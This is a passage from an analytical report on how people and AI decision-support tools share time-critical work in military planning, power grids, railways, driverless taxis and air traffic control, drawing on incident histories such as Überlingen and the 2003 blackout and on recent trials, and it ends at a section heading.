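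When a machine writes ten plans in eight seconds, the delay shifts to the person who checks them. If checking a plan properly takes two minutes, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff in DASH 2 needed to write three of their own. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The tools also ranked their solutions, and under time pressure a commander would probably look only at the top few.

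Having spare plans does make it easier for a person to add something, because a commander who wrongly rejects a good plan can take the next one on the list, which is probably good too. Suppose a share *a* of the plans are viable, and the commander rejects a share *c* of the bad plans and a share *f* of the good ones. If they check only the first plan, and take the second unchecked whenever they reject it, the improvement over always taking the first plan is

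*a*(1 − *a*)(*c* − *f*)

The team therefore beats the AI whenever the commander rejects bad plans at a higher rate than good ones. With 97% of plans viable, a commander who rejects half of the bad plans and a tenth of the good ones would raise the share of viable plans to about 98.2%. If each wrong rejection instead led to a bad plan, and each correct one to a good plan, the same commander would lower that share to 88.8%.

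This calculation assumes that faults in different plans are independent, but plans from the same tool may share a fault. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. If the software had ignored the weather altogether, the second plan might well fail for the same reason. The commander would then do better to tell the software about the clouds and ask for a new list, which would take only a few more seconds.

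The Air Force says a person will always make the final decision, but that can describe very different jobs. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps create the decision, from a human "on the loop", who makes some final decisions after the computer has done all the recommending, sorting and ranking. Elsewhere, "on the loop" usually means supervising a system that acts unless someone stops it. A commander with 30 seconds to choose from a ranked list can still make the final decision but has little chance to notice an option the software left out.

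### Knight Capital and the missing stop rule

People can also run out of time when they have much longer than 30 seconds. In the summer of 2012, a technician at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. Knight's software was conventional, not AI. When trading opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the eighth server ran obsolete code that kept sending orders without checking how many had already gone through.

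According to a 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's systems detected the error and sent staff 97 emails that mentioned it, starting at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before trading opened. But nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Because notification failed, Knight missed its only chance to fix the error without losing money.

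Once trading had begun, staff tried to diagnose the fault while the system kept running. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which caused those servers to run the obsolete code as well and made the losses worse. Knight had no procedure for such an incident. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not linked the limit to any automatic control, and the positions grew to more than $6 billion.

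Staff could tell that something was badly wrong without understanding the fault. An automatic stop at the limit, or an instruction to halt trading first and investigate afterwards, would have prevented most of the loss. The regulator fined Knight $12 million under a rule that already required such controls. A stop rule will sometimes interrupt a system that is working properly, but a trading firm can recover from a few lost minutes of business.

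### Überlingen and the priority rule

An aircraft in flight cannot stop while somebody investigates. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and issues commands to climb or descend. The two units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. The German accident investigators' 2004 report gives this sequence:

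| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller instructs the airliner to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The airliner's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended, and they collided fatally. They would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS, and the controller's instruction would probably have worked if both had ignored it.

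The crews had no time to work out whether the controller or TCAS should take priority, and the investigators found the regulations on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The airliner's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as more important and TCAS as an additional aid. Seventeen months earlier, two Japanese airliners had nearly collided after a similar conflict between a controller and TCAS.

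In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Controllers keep their authority for the rest of the flight. TCAS usually issues its commands 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other, so the rule gives it priority over the controller when too little time remains for discussion.

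Such a rule works only if the party that loses priority knows it has lost it. The controller at Überlingen could not see the TCAS commands on his screen. The cargo crew reported theirs by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but he did not notice the call. A controller who learns of a TCAS command must now leave that aircraft's flight path alone until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

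The rule's drawback is that pilots usually cannot correct a TCAS command that seems wrong. But each pilot sees the situation from only one cockpit, and a manoeuvre that looks safer from there may lead into the other aircraft's path.

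## What changes when one decision affects the rest of a network?

Grid dispatchers and train controllers have much the same difficulty as the pilots at Überlingen. Each manages one part of a network, but their decisions often affect parts that other people manage. A decision can be right for everything on the operator's own screens and still cause trouble hundreds of kilometres away.

### How a sensible local decision does damage elsewhere

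Electricity spreads over every available path, and when one line disconnects, its share moves to the others at once. Suppose three identical lines carry 180 megawatts between two cities, 60 each, and each can carry up to 100. If one disconnects, the other two carry 90 each, which is safe. If a second disconnects, the last line would have to carry all 180, so it disconnects too. Grid operators call a network "N−1 secure" if it can lose any one element and keep working. The three lines are N−1 secure only until the first one disconnects, and the operator then has to change something before the next fault.

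On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid company E.ON Netz switched off a line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. The power moved to other lines, and one of them came close to its limit. According to the final report by UCTE, then the association of European grid operators, the dispatchers decided to join two sections of a substation, expecting the current on that line to fall by about 80 amperes. They were in a hurry and did not simulate the change. They also did not know that the neighbouring company's equipment would disconnect the line at a lower current than their own would. The current rose by 67 amperes and the line disconnected. Within seconds the European grid broke into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power.

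Problems spread more slowly on railways. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) gives an example with three trains and two control areas. In the first area, one train overtakes another to resolve a conflict. In the second, a third train coming the other way has to pass both. If the plan for the second area is still based on the old order of the two trains, it includes a long, avoidable wait for the third.

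Agasucci (2023) points out that dispatchers inevitably have a limited view of such knock-on effects outside their own area. Germany's rail reliability task force, Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026), found that decisions optimised for one region sometimes worsen results for the whole system. Its proposed remedy relies partly on "start-to-destination pilots", people who would each follow a train along its whole route, for example a freight train from the port of Hamburg to the Austrian border, with authority to overrule the regional control centres.

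### A toy model of cascades

A simple model shows why coupling changes what counts as an improvement. Let each failure trigger *R* further failures on average, with *R* below 1. One initial failure causes *R* more, those cause *R*² more, and so on, so the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

Suppose a company installs AI that prevents half of its initial failures. Because the network seems safer, the company runs it closer to its limits, and *R* rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

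| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Initial failures a year | 100 | 50 |
| *R* | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected total per initial failure | 2 | 10 |
| Expected total a year | 200 | 500 |

Expected damage is 2.5 times as large, even though the AI did what the company bought it to do. Expected damage would have stayed the same if *R* had risen only to 0.75.

The company might not notice for a while. If the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, about 41% of initial failures trigger no others even when *R* is 0.9. Roughly one in 60 leads to more than a hundred failures in total. With 50 initial failures a year, the company has about a 40% chance of a full year without a cascade that large, and the AI would look successful in such a year.

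The model assumes that *R* stays the same during a cascade, that failures trigger others independently, that all failures do equal harm and that the network is too large to run out of things that can fail. The first assumption is the least realistic. In the three-line example, the first loss triggers nothing and the second brings down everything that remains. In a real grid, *R* therefore tends to rise during a cascade, so early action is more valuable than the formula implies.

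The model also changes how to judge an operator. An operator who prevents no initial failures but reduces *R* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected damage, while the same reduction from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers it by only a sixth. The damage from an operator's error likewise depends on how stressed the network is at the time.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of the largest blackout in North American history, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, thought little was wrong. According to the 2004 final report of the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout, the alarm software in their control room stopped working at 14:14. Measurements kept arriving, but the system no longer flagged abnormal ones, and the operators got no warning that it had stopped doing so.

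Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. The first was carrying about 44% of its rated limit. As each line was lost, its power moved onto the remaining lines, so the second was carrying 88% of its limit and the third 93%. Other companies called to ask about the disturbances, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their screens, which showed no alarms, over the calls. They realised only at about 15:42 that their computers were at fault.

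Two possible safeguards also failed. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted a crashed server but did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working again. The regional coordinator, which was responsible for monitoring several companies' networks, was without its own analysis software for much of the afternoon, partly because an engineer had switched off its automatic updates to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

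At 16:05:57 another major line disconnected, and after that no one could control the cascade. Seven minutes later about 50 million people in the United States and Canada were without power. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 could have prevented the blackout.

The operators had an hour between the first of the three line failures and the point of no return, far longer than the crews at Überlingen. They lacked the first level of situation awareness, perception, and did not know they lacked it. A silent alarm system looks the same whether the network is running normally or the alarm software has failed. Likewise, under routing, an operator who receives no referrals for an hour needs some way to tell whether the hour was uneventful or the system has failed. Sending a test case through the whole system every few minutes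 would show whether it was working, provided that a separate system raised an alarm when no answer arrived.

### What grids, railways and airspace have in common

Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of grid, rail and air traffic organisations, compared decisions in the three industries and found them very similar in structure. Operators choose from an enormous number of possible actions. Twenty switches with two positions each allow more than a million combinations, and a national grid has far more than twenty switches. Several operators, often from different companies, share each decision. Their aims conflict. For example, a train that waits for connecting passengers arrives late for everyone already on board. All of the operators must act on uncertain forecasts of things like weather, repairs and human behaviour.

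Mussi and colleagues propose dividing the problem in ways that people can follow. In a distributed design, each region has its own AI agent, and the agents exchange messages. In a hierarchical design, one agent sets an objective, such as reducing a region's load by 20%, and others work out the steps, so an operator can examine the objective and the steps separately. They also recommend building known physics and safety rules into the AI rather than having it learn everything from data.

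Coupling weakens the case for the distributed design, even though smaller decisions are easier to understand. An operator may understand and approve each region's plan without seeing that the plans conflict. The hierarchical design gives someone at the top a view of the whole, but that person depends on the AI's summary of what is happening at lower levels.

People's share of the work can also change as an event approaches. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) watched operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch grid and part of the German one, and asked them to think aloud. In their proposed design, the operator and the AI explore several possible overloads a day ahead without committing to a plan, because there is plenty of time but the forecasts differ. Within the day, they prepare a series of steps to take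 if conditions get worse. In real time, the operator restricts the search, for instance to one region and to actions that take less than five minutes, and the AI quickly finds a plan within those limits.

The last step makes good use of an operator who knows where the trouble is. If the operator picks the wrong region, the restriction excludes the right answer, and the AI will return the best plan for the wrong region. These designs are still proposals, and Koster and colleagues have not yet tested them against an AI that searches without restrictions.

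### Assistants in working control rooms

DB InfraGO, which runs most of Germany's railway tracks, has gone furthest in measuring an assistant in daily use. It has been piloting ADA-PMB since 2020. The software takes a snapshot of the traffic and searches for the order, tracks and speeds of trains that minimise total delay, allowing for each train's priority. It has 60 seconds to search, and it gives advice only if it can prove that its solution is within 10% of the best possible one. Zieger and Richta explain that they chose mathematical optimisation over machine learning because DB InfraGO must not favour one train company over another, and it would be hard to show that a black box had been fair. The software uses machine learning only to speed up the search.

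The 60-second limit also restricts how much of the network the software can consider. DB InfraGO therefore divides the network into areas and passes each area's plans to the next. In the example with three trains, the software would revise the second area's plan to account for the overtaking. Information moves only in the direction the trains travel, so a problem in the second area cannot change the decision in the first, and neighbouring areas may need several rounds before their plans fit together.

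Richta (2025) presented conference results for software that advises dispatchers on the order in which trains should merge around Frankfurt. Dispatchers followed 7,183 of 10,231 recommendations (70%). When trains ran as the software proposed, they gained about 100 seconds against the timetable on average, though the effect varied widely by location.

This is encouraging, but it does not show what the dispatchers contributed. They decided which advice to follow and may have rejected it mostly in difficult situations where trains would have lost time anyway. Many of the 3,048 refusals may also have been right. DB InfraGO could test this by replaying those situations in a simulator with the rejected advice and counting delays across the network, including those the decision caused in other areas.

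The pilots revealed a weakness in the human part of the process. A dispatcher has to read the advice in a separate window, find the trains on the main screen and telephone the signaller who controls the tracks. According to Zieger and Richta, advice goes unused especially when conflicts pile up and stress is high, which is when it should be most useful. Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* reports that DB InfraGO wants to replace the calls with a digital workflow by 2027. Signallers already use the advice directly on parts of the line between Munich and Lindau that no dispatcher watches, but the system remains advisory everywhere.

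TenneT's GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a grid control room, suggests ways to prevent overloads up to 24 hours ahead. It presents several options with the evidence for and against each, so that operators do more than accept or reject a single answer. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight of its users. The operators completed 90% of the set tasks by the study's scoring. The three who also rated their workload gave it zero out of 100, which suggests that the tasks were far less demanding than a difficult day in the control room. The study included no poor advice from the AI, and it examined whether operators could use the tool rather than whether their decisions improved.

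TenneT and DB both take part in AI4REALNET, a €4 million European project on AI for grids, railways and air traffic that runs until March 2027. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official report on its work up to September 2025, describes 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures. The performance result it highlights compares one kind of AI with another. Bessa (2026), published in *AINETUS* in February, presented the project's open-source assistant for power grids, which the partners planned to assemble at the French grid operator RTE that April. Neither source reports how operators working with AI performed compared with the same AI working alone.

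None of these evaluations with grid or rail operators had an AI-alone condition, although the project has what it needs to run one. Its simulators, Grid2Op for power grids and Flatland for railways, can present the same disruption to an operator, an AI and a team. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) uses Flatland to train AI agents to reschedule traffic. A fair score would cover the whole network. In Flatland, for example, trains can end up in a deadlock, unable to move for the rest of the run. A team that kept its own trains punctual by causing a deadlock in the next region should get a low score.

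### When every machine asks for help at once

The AINETUS assistant includes a tool designed to predict when an AI agent is about to fail. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe a similar earlier proposal, in which the AI alerts the operator in advance if it has little confidence in its own actions. Such warnings work well if they arrive one at a time, but in a coupled system many may arrive together, because one event can lower the confidence of many AI agents at once.

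On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests for confirmation spiked. This created a backlog, and the slow replies added to congestion on already jammed streets.

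A staffing level that is comfortable in normal conditions can be far too low when many requests arrive at once. For example, suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours and each request takes a minute. Four operators would be busy only 42% of the time. If a power failure then causes 500 cars to ask for help within ten minutes, the four operators need just over two hours to answer them all, and the average car waits nearly an hour. The queue formula in the section on security centres does not predict this delay because it assumes that requests arrive independently.

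Employing enough people for the worst day would leave most of them idle on every other day. Waymo instead announced a software update that would give cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The update in effect replaces hundreds of separate decisions with one for the whole fleet. A control room could also make one decision for all requests with a common cause, much as DeepCASE does with security alerts. But a wrong decision would then affect every car at once, whereas 500 separate decisions would probably include some right ones.

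### The same model in every control room

Shared AI models create the same risk on a larger scale. Suppose five neighbouring grid companies each use an AI that has a 5% chance of misjudging a certain kind of storm. If the five models err independently, the chance that all of them are wrong is about one in three million. If all five companies use the same model, the chance is one in 20. The expected number of companies that misjudge the storm is the same in both cases, but with a shared model they all misjudge it together, so none is in a position to help the others.

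Operators would reduce this risk more by judging the storm for themselves than by starting from the model's answer. Shi and colleagues found that groups who saw a model's candidate answers caught fewer of its errors than unaided groups did, so the operators in five control rooms may add less independent judgement than their number suggests.

Identical models can also make conflicting decisions even when each decision is correct given the information available. Suppose three rail regions each have to divert trains, and each region's software shows room for two more on the same bypass. Each region sends two, so six trains arrive where there is room for two.

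Every company could use different software, but that has drawbacks too. In 2006, the two companies at either end of the German line worked with different limits for it, which helped cause the blackout. It seems better for neighbours to share their data and plans but keep an independent method for checking them. Control rooms already have physics-based simulations that can do this. Bessa describes these as robust but sometimes too slow for real-time decisions, so they are better suited to checking a plan made an hour ahead than one made during an emergency.

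### Who should handle a cascade that nobody has seen before?

People who want to keep operators in charge of infrastructure often cite the risk of an unprecedented crisis. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI can handle the kinds of variation in its training data, but that the worst infrastructure failures involve surprises nobody had modeled, which may cause an AI to freeze, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They therefore propose "bounded autonomy", in which AI would act alone where people are too slow, such as in balancing a grid within milliseconds. People would supervise routine operation, and the AI would need a person's approval to restore service. In a major crisis, people would set the goals and limits within which the AI could act.

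Sharma and Pursiainen concede that people also do badly in crises, because stress narrows their attention and lowers their tolerance for complexity. Their argument is conceptual and includes no data on how well people or AI perform. Past blackouts are better evidence, and they show operators making mistakes. In 2003, operators dismissed phone calls that gave them correct information. In 2006, they made a change that had the opposite of its intended effect, which they could have foreseen with a standard calculation.

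An unprecedented event is also new to the people on duty. Few dispatchers have been through the collapse of a large grid, while an AI can practise on thousands of simulated collapses. The main limitation of this practice is what the simulations leave out. A grid simulator probably doesn't include overgrown trees or cruise ships, which people know about without special training. People have less of an advantage over today's general-purpose AI models, which also know what trees do to power lines and could have taken those telephone calls in 2003. The argument from surprise applies best to narrow systems that have learned from one network's records.

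Operators can do very little once a cascade is moving fast, as it did for seven minutes in 2003 and for seconds in 2006. In 2006, automatic equipment stopped the collapse in western Europe by cutting off customers according to rules that engineers had set in advance. The German task force wants more preparation of this kind on the railways, with plans that infrastructure and train companies agree on beforehand and activate "at the push of a button". The Munich suburban railway already uses some of these plans. Like other limits set in advance, they help only with disruptions that somebody has foreseen.

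The case for people is stronger in the hours before a cascade and the hours or days after it. Restoring a grid is slow enough for discussion, the damage differs every time, and somebody has to decide whether a hospital, a water works or a steel plant gets power first. An AI could still plan the switching sequence better than people do, and a restoration exercise in a simulator would be a good way to test this. Setting priorities among customers is different because a simulator can show how long each would wait but can't determine whose wait matters most.

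## What have trials and deployments in air traffic control shown?

Air traffic control is high-volume, time-critical and interconnected. UK controllers handle as many as 8,000 aircraft a day, according to Karp and Iannotta in the magazine *Aerospace America*. Two airliners flying towards each other, each at 480 knots, close at 16 nautical miles a minute. If they are 80 miles apart at the same height, the controller has less than five minutes before they come within the usual minimum separation of five miles. Turning one of them away can put it in the path of a third aircraft.

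The controller also has many possible instructions to choose from. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that controllers usually assign headings in steps of five degrees and have about 20 flight levels to choose from between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. That gives 1,440 combinations of heading and level for one aircraft and more than two million for a pair.

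Air traffic control includes two different jobs. Controllers keep aircraft apart within a block of airspace, working minutes ahead. Traffic managers choose routes and departure times hours ahead so that no sector receives more flights than it can handle. A controller's mistake can cause a collision, while a traffic manager's mistake usually causes delay. The best test of AI alone is in keeping aircraft apart and the largest deployment is in managing traffic flow, so success in one is weak evidence about the other.

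### An exam for trainee controllers

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which controls most UK airspace. It is trying to find out how far an AI agent can control a sector by itself. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project gave two agents the simulator exams from the five-month Basic course that every NATS trainee takes. Earlier research mostly used simplified versions of the job, so a good score was little evidence of how well an agent could control real traffic.

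Each agent controlled three unseen 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then read the reports together and rated each skill "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory". A trainee needs a "satisfactory" in every skill. The assessment covered four of the course's six skills: safety, planning, controlling (giving effective instructions) and coordination (delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed). It left out radio communication, because the agents sent their instructions through software, and human factors such as resilience after a mistake.

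Neither agent had learned its method from data. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon treats each flight as a series of waypoints and heights, and keeps adjusting them to find a safe and efficient plan.

| Agent and date | Planning | Controlling | Coordination | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
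| Hawk, January 2025 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | pass | pass | pass | fail |

Falcon's one good mark was partly due to its design, because the developers had required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Hawk improved because the developers acted on the instructors' written comments. In January, the instructors noted three cases of aircraft leaving the sector at the wrong level. The developers then gave exit levels a higher priority and made Hawk search for conflicts earlier. In August, every aircraft left at the right level.

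Time pressure also contributed to one AI agent's failure. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says that the developers had to limit how far ahead the agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, which weakened its long-term planning. Cannon attributes this to a lack of processing power rather than a faulty method. If he is right, faster code would help.

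To check the marking, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The instructors agreed reasonably well, scoring 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement) known as Kendall's W, though two instructors could easily differ over a borderline performance. They were as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees. The project did not use these runs to rank the agents against the trainees, so Hawk's marks show how it performed against the standard for the first stage of training, not against a typical trainee, let alone a licensed controller.

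### Why an agent can fail on safety with no near misses

The exam required aircraft to stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. According to the assessor's comments, both agents maintained this separation throughout. They failed because the course also requires controllers to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if the controller said nothing more.

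Suppose one airliner is cruising at 30,000 feet and another, at 25,000, needs to climb to 34,000 across its path. A controller might calculate that the second will pass through 30,000 feet while the two are still eight miles apart, and clear it all the way up. The two stay separated if it climbs as expected, but if the pilot responds late or the aircraft is heavy, it may reach 30,000 feet just as the other arrives. A controller who ensures separation clears the climb only to 29,000 feet, waits for the aircraft to pass each other and then clears the rest of the climb.

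The assessor found six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction in Hawk's 90 minutes of simulated traffic, or about one lapse every 13 minutes.

There is a statistical reason to mark the method as well as the outcome. If an agent loses separation at random *λ* times an hour, the chance that it gets through 1.5 hours without doing so is

*e*^(−1.5*λ*)

An agent that lets aircraft get too close twice an hour on average still has about a 5% chance of completing a 90-minute run without doing so. A clean run therefore cannot rule out a rate of nearly two an hour, which would be terrible in a real sector. An examiner can learn much more from the same short run by looking for plans that depend on luck.

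A machine could need less margin than a person to allow for pilots who act late and unexpected winds, because it monitors constantly and can correct a slow climb within seconds. This advantage is lost if the radio fails, because the pilot cannot hear the correction.

A newer Bluebird agent, Mallard, is designed to apply this standard when it plans. According to Kent and colleagues, Mallard simulates each proposed instruction before issuing it, with varying winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of communication. If the instruction would create a conflict with a third aircraft, Mallard tries to resolve that too, and continues until it has a safe plan for the whole sector. It simplifies the search by keeping aircraft on fixed GPS-guided lanes. So far it has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and Kent and colleagues leave a full evaluation to future work.

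Mallard is also rule-based. Some researchers instead train agents by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error in a simulator. Kent and colleagues object that such agents are hard to verify and often issue streams of tiny heading changes, which would overwhelm pilots. These are real obstacles to using them, but Hawk's failure in August 2025 is weak evidence of how a learning system, or one of today's strongest general-purpose models, would do in the same exam.

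### The live trials planned for 2026

Bluebird's next step was to test an agent on live traffic. In a preparatory trial with recorded flights, one agent controlled the airspace over London between 20,000 and 30,000 feet while human controllers handled the layer above. The controllers then commented on the agent's work, and the Turing Institute called the results "promising".

For the 2026 trials, Karp and Iannotta describe a one-way feed from the operations room at Swanwick, in southern England. The agent would receive the same live information as the controllers but send its instructions only to simulated aircraft, so there would be no risk to passengers. Researchers would then compare the performance of this "shadow" agent with that of the controllers directing the real flights, which would provide the comparison with professionals that the exam lacks.

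Its weakness is that once the agent gives an instruction that the controller did not, the simulated aircraft leaves the path of the real one, and everything after that depends on the simulator. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), which describes the simulator, therefore requires it to vary aircraft performance realistically. Carvell and colleagues checked the simulator against the training college's own. In each of the three exams, at least 92% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically of their positions in the college's simulator. This does not show how closely either simulator matches real aircraft.

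The outcome of the live trials remains unknown. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, a Bluebird-funded study from November, report no trial results and say that how agents might be deployed is still "unspecified". They consider two options, in which an agent could either control the sector under a controller's supervision or recommend actions for a controller to accept or reject. Supervising an agent would give controllers less practice, and in the UK they must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified.

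Procter and Rouncefield also watched controllers in two UK operations rooms. Controllers working with a familiar, experienced colleague used shortcuts and unspoken agreements that moved aircraft through more quickly and with less fuel, but with a newcomer they were more cautious and spelled out their intentions. They also kept track of how busy colleagues were so they could interrupt at a good moment. An exam that tests an agent by itself doesn't measure these skills, and an agent that lacked them could slow down the people around it even if its own sector ran well.

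### One controller and a digital colleague

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has gone further with human-AI teams in its LOKI project, where a digital controller called DIRC shares a sector with one human controller. Sectors normally have two controllers, one to instruct pilots and one to plan, and one person does both jobs only when traffic is light, such as at night. DLR wants to change this because Europe is short of about 700 controllers and air traffic control accounts for more than half of current delays, according to Böhm, Meier and colleagues in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*.

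DLR first gave a single controller better assistance tools. In simulations, this worked with traffic of up to 80% of a sector's officially declared capacity. But there were so many tools that using them became extra work. DLR therefore designed a digital controller that directly instructs the flights it can handle and leaves the rest to the human controller.

The 80% figure is for one person with assistance tools, so it doesn't show how much traffic a person and DIRC could handle together. A fair test of the team would give the same traffic to the usual two controllers and to one controller with DIRC, then compare separation losses, delays and each person's workload. Synergy would be harder to test because DIRC takes only the flights that suit it, so the concept doesn't include an AI doing the whole job alone to compare with the team.

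Sharing a busy sector in this way also requires a plan in case DIRC stops working. If it failed in a sector at 100% of declared capacity, the controller would suddenly have a quarter more traffic than a single person had managed with the assistance tools. More time to think would not solve this, because the aircraft keep moving. The plan would need a second controller close by, or neighbouring sectors with room to hold traffic back.

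Sharing a sector with a digital controller takes a person's attention even when everything works. Böhm and colleagues tested two ways for the digital controller to ask the person for a decision. One was based on the strips of flight data that controllers traditionally use, and the other on a separate display with its own traffic picture. Four controllers and six other air traffic experts took part. Each looked at a still picture of traffic, heard a tone, dealt with the request and then returned to the picture, where something had changed.

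| | Flight strips | Separate display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to deal with a request | 19.6 seconds | 18.9 seconds |
| Noticed the change, all requests | 67% | 63% |
| After a conflict between aircraft | 100% | 88% |
| After an emergency | 44% | 63% |
| After a request to redirect a flight | 56% | 38% |

These results can't show which design is better, because the sample is too small and different kinds of request came with different changes to the picture. But participants missed about a third of the changes after spending only 19 seconds on something else. In that time, the two airliners at the start of this section would close by about five miles, the full required separation. Using static pictures may exaggerate the problem, since a moving aircraft is easier to notice, but giving participants only one task at a time and no real traffic to worry about may understate it.

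Participants were also unsure how to divide the sector. Some liked a simple rule that gave DIRC, the digital controller, everything above about 36,500 feet, but they thought the boundary would complicate an emergency. For example, an aircraft that loses cabin pressure has to descend at once, so responsibility for it would pass from DIRC to the human controller during the emergency.

### SMART and its chain of review

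The largest deployment avoids these difficulties by not using AI to keep aircraft apart. On 21 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using SMART, a planning tool built by Air Space Intelligence, at three airports around Washington. On 10 November, it extended the tool to the airspace of all 22 US en-route control centres.

The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a planning layer that predicts congestion and suggests routes and departure times before flights leave. It draws on about 200 streams of data, including schedules, weather and the number of controllers on duty. SMART might improve routing around storms. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA currently closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather, although storms have irregular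 edges and gaps that aircraft could safely use.

AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* sets out the chain of human review:

1. FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's output and forward recommendations.
2. The FAA's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, passes them to local facilities.
3. Managers at each facility decide whether to use them.
4. Controllers remain responsible for keeping the aircraft apart.

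In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), Phillip Buckendorf, the developer's chief executive, says, "The machine never makes a decision." The AI proposes and people approve, and if nobody responds, the flight keeps its original plan. This default is fairly harmless for a planning tool because ignoring good advice usually causes only a delay. Planning before departure can also give reviewers time to check the advice, which a controller with two converging aircraft does not have.

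The stages of review are not independent checks if every reviewer relies on the same SMART forecast. Local managers could contribute facts that SMART lacks, but its data already include one obvious candidate, a shortage of controllers on a particular shift.

### What 180 reroutes can show

According to the FAA, SMART had helped to find new routes for 180 flights by 10 November, and on average each one took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day over 50 days, and a total saving of 30 hours and roughly 14,000 gallons. The FAA also mentions a flight from Tampa to Dallas that arrived 42 minutes sooner, but the agency picked that flight as an example, so it doesn't show the typical result.

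The figures show that recommendations can get through the chain of review in time to be useful. They don't isolate SMART's contribution to the saving, because traffic managers rerouted flights before it existed and might have found some of the same routes. They also cover only the flights that changed course. A shorter route for one aircraft can crowd a sector and delay others, so a full evaluation would measure the change in delay across the network.

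The figures also don't show whether the reviewers improved on SMART's advice, because they include only the reroutes that went ahead, not the recommendations that people rejected. Even 180 reroutes without a safety problem would be consistent with a true rate as high as one in 60.

The FAA could learn much more from data that SMART must already produce. SMART makes each recommendation before a person reviews it, so the FAA could store them all and replay the same days in a simulator three times, once with every recommendation applied, once with only the approved ones, and once with the plans that traffic managers would have made without SMART. This would compare how the AI alone, people alone, and the two together handle identical traffic.

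### The dispute over the rollout

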